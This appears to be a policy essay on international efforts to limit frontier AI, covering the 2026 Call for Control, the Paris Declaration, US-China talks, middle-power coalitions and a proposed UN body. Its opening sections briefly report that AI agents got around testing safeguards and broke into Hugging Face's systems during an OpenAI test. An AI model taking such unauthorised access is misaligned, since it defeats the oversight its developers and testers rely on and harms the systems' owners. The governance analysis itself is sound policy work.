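The binding treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed in 2025. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it had not taken effect a year after opening for signature.

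Even with enough ratifications, the convention would do little to limit frontier AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its strictest requirements apply to governments' own use of AI. Each party decides how to address the risks from private companies, and need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. Parties must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but they can decide against one.

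Few countries have regularly taken part in this diplomacy. In 2024, a UN advisory body reviewed seven leading initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same gap. He also argues that companies and campaigners may take part, but states still set the agenda and decide what happens to the resulting promises, nearly all of which are non-binding.

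### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. On 21 September, the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched their Call for Control. It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but does not name the incident. The UN panel warned the same day that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*.

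The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
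- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first request is oddly addressed to companies, which can promise to test their models but cannot make testing mandatory. Only governments can do that, and the leaders who signed did not promise to pass such a law. Eight of the 20 states already have one because they belong to the EU, whose AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The other twelve could have used the Call to commit to something similar, but it leaves the task to the companies.

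The third request is the most ambitious thing any group of leaders has put in a joint text on AI. An institution that could verify compliance would go well beyond the testing network. But the leaders only asked states to explore it, and crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, not necessarily a pause. They also didn't say what the thresholds should be or who would set them.

### The Paris Declaration

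Seven weeks later, President Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Declaration. Companies were full participants. They had also met leaders at the G7 summit in Evian that June. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes it as only the second G7 summit to include a formal session with private companies. The Declaration cites the Evian meeting and the Call as part of its groundwork.

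The agreement's first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare developers far more easily.

The second concerns responsibility. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Here the Declaration goes further than the Call, which asks for tests before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

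Governments promise less under this heading. They recognise a need for laws on who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage in another country, but do not commit to passing them. On open-weight models, developers do no more than acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

The third commitment is to share information and early warnings. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents. The text mentions only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet decided whether to build one. They make a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

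The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised. The clause therefore requires nothing of developers in countries without such standards. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the US government, which has the most power over them, did not sign.

The published versions also differ by one word. The French and Dutch texts list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not. This has little practical effect because no version specifies who would verify what.

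### Who signed and who stayed away

News reports disagree about the number of signatories, mainly because both texts stayed open to new ones. The Call's official launch list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 states. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Aguirre wrote of 22 countries, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries and the Commission.

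On the day the Paris Declaration was signed, the Canadian government listed six states, ten companies and four research and civil society groups as signatories. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list the next day that adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI of Japan.

| | States |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
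| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

By these lists, 24 states have signed at least one of the texts, but only five have signed both, which is a small core for a coalition. That number may understate how much the governments agree, since one that signed the Call in September could support everything in the Paris text but have missed the meeting. Britain's signature is more informative because Britain refused to sign at the previous Paris meeting.

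Neither the United States nor China is on either list. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, a week before the White House signed its own voluntary accord with American companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless took part in the November meeting in Paris, according to Stanciuc. Google and Meta did not sign the Declaration, nor did any Chinese developer.

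China prefers other forums. The Next Web (2026) describes China working through the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group it helped found. China is also promoting its own AI cooperation organisation, announced in July 2025. The United States leads a rival grouping called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chain for chips and AI. In May 2026 the two countries said they would work together on guardrails for AI, but they had released few details by mid-June.

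China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, so its absence from texts drafted in Europe does not show that it opposes their content. The American refusal is more explicit, but American companies have still made promises abroad that their government would not make for them.

### How the two texts measure up

The earlier agreements suggest seven things to look for in an agreement that is meant to last.

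| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 states and the European Commission at launch | 9 states and 9 companies |
| Obligation | None; makes requests of companies, governments and UN members | Political commitments to evaluate, disclose, share alerts and be able to shut models down |
| Starting threshold | None | None |
| Incentives | Asks for wider access to expertise and evaluation | Mentions incentives for safety but creates none |
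| Verification | Suggests an institution that could enable it | Independent evaluation of developers' models; no check on states |
| Revision | No procedure or date | No procedure or date |
| Exit | No clause | No clause |

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem. A text with no legal duties can start without a threshold, and governments can leave it without an exit clause. The lack of incentives matters more. The Paris repository would be public, so a government that never signed could use it as freely as one that did. Public access is the right choice for safety, but it gives states no reason to join. Companies have more to gain from signing, since a signature may reassure customers and regulators, and this benefit doesn't depend much on what the company does afterwards.

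The worst omission may turn out to be the review date, because governments that have agreed to meet again and report on their progress at least have to prepare an account of it.

### Whether general texts lead to limits

Critics object that the Paris Declaration sets no shared risk limits. One developer might withhold any model that helps more than 20% of amateurs through a dangerous laboratory procedure, while another sets its limit at 50%. If both run the same test on similar models and get 35%, the first will withhold its model and the second will release its own, and both will have kept every promise in the Declaration. Common tests alone would not prevent this, though everyone could see it happen.

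Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made a similar complaint about that September's appeals at the UN. He welcomed them but wanted every country to license AI systems before developers build or release them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut unsafe companies out of its market. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself. These demands would meet much more resistance than the Declaration, which nine governments and nine companies signed in an afternoon.

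Defenders of such texts can reply that cooperation on ozone and climate also began with general promises, made in framework conventions years before any binding limits. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a treaty that would follow the same sequence for AI.

The comparison is only partly fair, because the governments in Vienna did more than make general promises. They signed a treaty, which gave them a permanent secretariat and regular meetings once it took effect. They also passed a resolution asking UNEP to continue work on a CFC protocol, which they aimed to adopt in 1987. The climate convention likewise required its parties to review their weak emissions aim at their first meeting. In both cases governments had set a date for returning to the harder question. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have set no such date, and governments have already missed the one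 deadline they set themselves for shared thresholds, the Paris summit of February 2025.

More than three years have passed since the Bletchley summit on AI, already longer than the two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

Britain and Norway followed up three days after the Paris meeting by signing the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers sharing methods for testing AI and knowledge of its risks. It commits them only to "explore" such cooperation and says that it creates no rights or obligations. Still, institutes that exchange methods may later find it easier to agree on what counts as a dangerous result.

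The signatories have several chances to set a deadline. The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. At any of these meetings, governments could take up the thresholds they promised in Seoul.

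## Limiting frontier AI with or without the United States and China

Governments could agree at any of the meetings planned for 2027 on a level of danger at which developers must stop. Such an agreement would achieve little unless it covered developers in the United States and China, who build most of the strongest models. The two powers could agree first and then bring in everyone else, or other states could jointly press both of them. The United States or a group of democracies could also lead a coalition without China, and the United Nations could create a permanent institution.

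### Who could block a limit and who could help impose one

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI middle powers as places that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets, regional rule-makers or negotiators. France and Canada count as middle powers because their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, are estimated to use less training compute than frontier developers.

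The United States also has most of the hardware. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that it had about 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15%, though their data covered only a small part of the total and are now well over a year old. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was defending American chip controls, said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expect the two countries to approach parity in AI and think China could lead in language models by 2030 (InternetUA, *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю*, 2026).

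In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that either power could ruin a limit within months by refusing it, and that the rest of the world would need longer to do so.

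Other governments have more power to help impose a limit than to block one, because they control things that frontier developers need.

| Who | What they control | How soon withholding it would slow frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading developers, most AI compute and the leading chip designs | At once for its own developers |
| China | The closest rival developers, its own chip industry and many critical minerals | At once for its own developers |
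| Netherlands | The only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips | Over years, since chip factories keep the machines they have |
| Taiwan and South Korea | Factories for most advanced chips and much of their memory | Over months, as deliveries stop |
| EU and other large markets | Paying customers | Gradually, through lost revenue |
| Countries that host foreign data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates | Sites and electricity | At once at those sites, though developers can build elsewhere |

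The United States has leverage over some of these suppliers too. The Dutch machines contain American parts, which has helped Washington press the Netherlands to restrict sales to China. The Netherlands would find it much harder to use these machines to limit American chip supplies.

### An American and Chinese agreement that others join

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence. The institute argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.

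The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban is strict, since the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above the limit.

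To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and move large groups of them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside those facilities. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, a hidden cluster of that size could reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in a week, but would take two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

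Better algorithms would make these limits less effective over time, as they would any fixed limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore also bans some AI research, which is its most controversial provision. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs use only permitted methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But if AI models can do much of the research, inspectors who watch only human researchers will miss part of it.

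The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and they could admit others later. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the council can change the rules quickly, without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify a new threshold. But the two rivals could deadlock, and other countries would have to follow rules they had no vote on, at least at first.

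Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, much as the ozone treaty cut off outsiders' supply of CFCs. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take other measures to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other state. This is plausible for the many countries that buy their chips and AI services from abroad.

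They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving AI safety problems. They also accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to any of this, which is the strongest objection to the approach.

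### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Relations have improved somewhat since then. In September 2026, amid calls for a halt to the most dangerous AI work, President Trump rejected global AI governance at the UN but received President Xi in Washington the same week. The two governments agreed to create a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

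The governments also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the talks are not necessarily limited to the systems that Scher and colleagues fear. Neither government has made clear which incidents are serious enough to report.

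Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military actions on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this will work. A commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is arguably "involved", so no one can check the promise until the governments define that word.

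At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position while the Americans refuse. His call would be much more credible if China offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

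Chips remain a source of conflict. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own industry. As this continues, China will make more chips at home, and the United States will know less about how many China has.

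So far the two governments have agreed only to measures that leave each free to build stronger models. Arms control has often begun this way. Scher and colleagues also propose a staged version of their treaty that would start with openness and confidence-building, and an incident channel would fit into it. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and did not limit their missiles until 1972. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

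### A coalition of middle powers that presses both

If the two powers will not limit AI themselves, other states could try to make them. One published design starts from the position of a country that has no chance of winning a race to superintelligence. It can ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, but it has little influence over whether the winner keeps the technology under control. The design offers such countries a binding treaty instead:

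1. Members accept limits and inspections for themselves, using something like the verification rules in Scher and colleagues' draft.
2. They stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict the AI services they buy from them.
3. If a non-member moves towards superintelligence, members respond with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
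4. A state that joins the inspections escapes the penalties, and each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest.

This resembles the trade provisions of the Montreal Protocol, except that the largest producers would start outside the agreement, so its success depends on whether they believe the threats.

Suppose ten middle powers threaten the United States with an embargo on AI hardware. Carrying it out would cost each of them $40 billion in lost trade and American retaliation, and each values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $2 trillion. If the embargo lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, each member gains $200 billion, five times its cost. But if all ten contribute equally, a single member's participation lowers the chance by only one point. That is worth $20 billion to the member, half its cost, so each would rather leave the embargo to the other nine.

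A country with an irreplaceable product has a stronger reason to act. If Dutch lithography machines accounted for four of the ten points, taking part would be worth $80 billion to the Netherlands. The United States could make the same calculation and concentrate its retaliation on the Netherlands until the cost to the Dutch exceeded $80 billion. The other members of the coalition would have to promise in advance to share the loss, which the supporters of the shipping framework failed to do in 2025.

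The harshest penalties are not credible, because Japan, South Korea and much of Europe rely on American forces for their defence and are unlikely to isolate the American economy over a danger whose size experts dispute. Milder penalties are more credible but might take too long, since a developer close to superintelligence could build it before a Dutch embargo had much effect.

Middle powers have also required little of AI developers in their own laws. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22% of their provisions on general-purpose AI were binding. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. A government that does not require this at home will have trouble persuading Washington that it would start a trade war over a far more demanding rule.

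Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and focus on how people use the models. In his view, no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He is probably right about a cap on the strongest models, but middle powers might still influence how companies test them.

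Whether EU rules affect AI models sold elsewhere depends on what the rules require. If the EU asks for extra paperwork, a company can prepare it for European customers and sell the same model elsewhere with less disclosure. If the EU requires changes to the model itself, making separate versions may cost more than using the safer design everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite researchers on both sides of this question. A middle-power coalition would therefore do best to agree on a few safety measures that developers must build into their models, and to require them in every member's market.

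### A coalition led by the United States or limited to democracies

On 21 September, OpenAI called for the United States to lead an international coalition that would coordinate AI standards, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, had published a more detailed proposal in June. He wants independent assessors to test every model above a compute threshold, and governments to be able to block or reverse its release. The tests would cover the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Democracies would coordinate their rules and share advanced chips with trusted partners while restricting their adversaries' access. Amodei hopes that every country will eventually take part.

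A coalition that held back Chinese AI developers could give American developers more time to be careful. If their rivals were 18 months behind instead of six, American developers could spend a year on safety and still be ahead. But companies and governments would have to agree beforehand to use the time that way, or they might build stronger models instead. OpenAI and Anthropic would also benefit commercially from such a coalition.

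In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026), a former UN official, welcomes Amodei's support for binding rules but rejects a closed group of states. He argues that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances, so inspectors must be able to look wherever the danger is. He also expects countries to resist rules they did not help write. Many developing countries have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, yet they appear in Amodei's essay only as possible recipients of benefits.

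Ryan points to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which included rivals as well as friends. The comparison supports him only partly, because the agency's compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers can choose what to open to inspectors. An AI inspectorate on that model could not compel inspections in the countries that mattered most.

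A coalition of democracies would still be useful against misuse. Its members could require tests for biological and cyber dangers even if China refused, and those rules would cover most of the leading developers. Leaving China out is a much bigger problem for a cap on the strongest models, because American developers would have to stop while their closest competitors carried on.

The American government has its own voluntary arrangement with companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which brought together President Trump and leading firms on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Declaration, so in this respect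 the accord reaches further than the agreement among governments. A later treaty could use the auditors' records if they are comparable, but the accord places no limit on anybody in China.

The United States also leads the supply-chain group Pax Silica. By June its members included the EU, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, presented it as part of a plan to "win the AI race".

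In mid-November some of these governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. InternetUA, citing a Financial Times report, lists nine signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) adds Singapore, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also puts the total at ten. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later.

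The signatories promised to protect AI technology that could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. They will identify infrastructure that is vulnerable to Chinese interference and share information about where their supply chains depend too much on one source. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the group an "exclusive small circle" and accused its members of blockading the supply chain.

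The declaration could help governments limit AI in the future, since a government that knows where its chips and factories are is better prepared to count them for a treaty. But its members are collecting this information to stay ahead of China, and China has little reason to trust it.

Pax Silica also makes a middle-power coalition less likely. At least five of the nine states that signed the Paris Declaration belong to it: Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips, is also a member. These governments can support safety rules and secure American chips without contradicting themselves, but they would have to choose between the two if the safety coalition embargoed the United States.

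### A permanent institution under the United Nations

Ryan would begin with a General Assembly process on how to verify limits on frontier AI. States most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards for testing and reporting. Eventually, a body with wide membership would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The UN would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors. The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked UN members to explore something similar.

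A UN institution could give every country a say and would not have to be dismantled if two leaders fell out. It could also accept inspectors from countries that neither Washington nor Beijing considers an enemy. Middle powers could pay for much of it.

The UN General Assembly cannot order a state to open its data centres to inspectors, and the United States and China can both veto action by the Security Council. The United States voted against even the UN's scientific panel, which can only write reports, so it is very unlikely to accept a body that could halt the use of an American model. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the UN would struggle to include it because it is not a member and China would oppose its separate participation.

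Even with great-power support, institutions of this kind have taken a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and it opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its inspection work, took effect in 1970. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think an agreement on superintelligence would fail if even one country stayed out and built it, because a single uncontrolled system might threaten everyone.

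### Whether governments will act before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House are pessimistic about all of these routes. They argue in a 2026 study, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, that private companies hold the information on what models can do, rivalry prevents binding promises, and international bodies lack enforcement power. They expect meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

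Crises have helped governments reach agreements before. The discovery of the ozone hole ended a stalemate that years of forecasts had failed to end. After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a treaty requiring states to notify others of such accidents. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

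A crisis might not have the same effect with AI. When a reactor explodes, other countries can measure the fallout, but after a large cyberattack, governments may disagree for months about who or what was responsible. A frightened government might also conclude that it needs stronger AI for its own defence. And if the first unmistakable warning is a system that people can no longer control, the warning will come too late.

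The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a small test of the argument. Governments responded with the Call for Control and later the Paris Declaration, neither of which contains a binding limit. The incident may not have been serious enough to lead to one, but nobody knows how much worse an incident would have to be.

Scher and colleagues offer a different answer to rivalry between the United States and China. They assume that the two will distrust each other, and propose giving each the right to check the other's compliance through its own intelligence and joint inspections. Neither government would then have to rely on the other's word.

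Ryan also thinks governments should start work on inspections early because they are hard to design. His example is the talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, ending a decade of work. He takes this as a reason to invest in better methods. The collapse is also a warning that a finished design is not enough, since a government has to want an agreement before it will let inspectors in.

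Verification can therefore replace much of the trust two governments would need to agree on a limit, but only if both already want one. A crisis might persuade them, though the political attention it creates could fade within months. If governments waited for a crisis before working out how to count chips and audit training runs, they would probably end up with another declaration. Chatham House may well be right about when leaders will act, which makes it more urgent to have the methods ready beforehand.

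Some change could also come without a crisis or a treaty. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner's view that voluntary promises can gradually become shared tests and standards that customers expect companies to meet. The American auditors and the Paris repository of test results could contribute to this. However, customers are more likely to demand a reliable product than to insist that nobody build a stronger one.

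### Which route the precedents favour

| Precedent | Why it worked or failed | What it favours for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | States with most of the world's CFC production agreed, then brought in others with trade bans and money | An American and Chinese agreement that others join |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and an existing agency could inspect | The same, with an international agency to do the inspecting |
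| Landmine ban | Most members could give up mines even though the great powers kept theirs | A middle-power coalition for rules against misuse, but not for a cap |
| Shipping framework | American threats reached each supporter separately | A middle-power coalition only if its members share the cost of retaliation |
| EU carbon border charge | The EU controlled access to its own market and needed no outsider's consent | Market rules set by democracies or middle powers |
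| UN climate talks | A few states could weaken a text that most supported | A UN body for evidence and inspections, but not for deciding the limits |

The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are the most relevant precedents for a cap on the strongest models, because countries outside either treaty could have defeated its purpose. In each case, the states with the most power over the danger settled the main terms before most of the others joined. That counts strongly in favour of an agreement between the United States and China, but AI lacks the support for limits that both treaties had from leading states. The United States wanted limits on CFCs by 1987, and both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the superpowers keep their own arsenals, whereas a cap on frontier AI would restrain the United States and China first.

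The United States and China could more easily agree to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Such an agreement would do little about loss of control, but it would require inspectors, common tests and a shared definition of an incident. Middle powers could start developing these now, just as governments set up the IAEA more than a decade before the United States and the Soviet Union had a treaty for it to verify.
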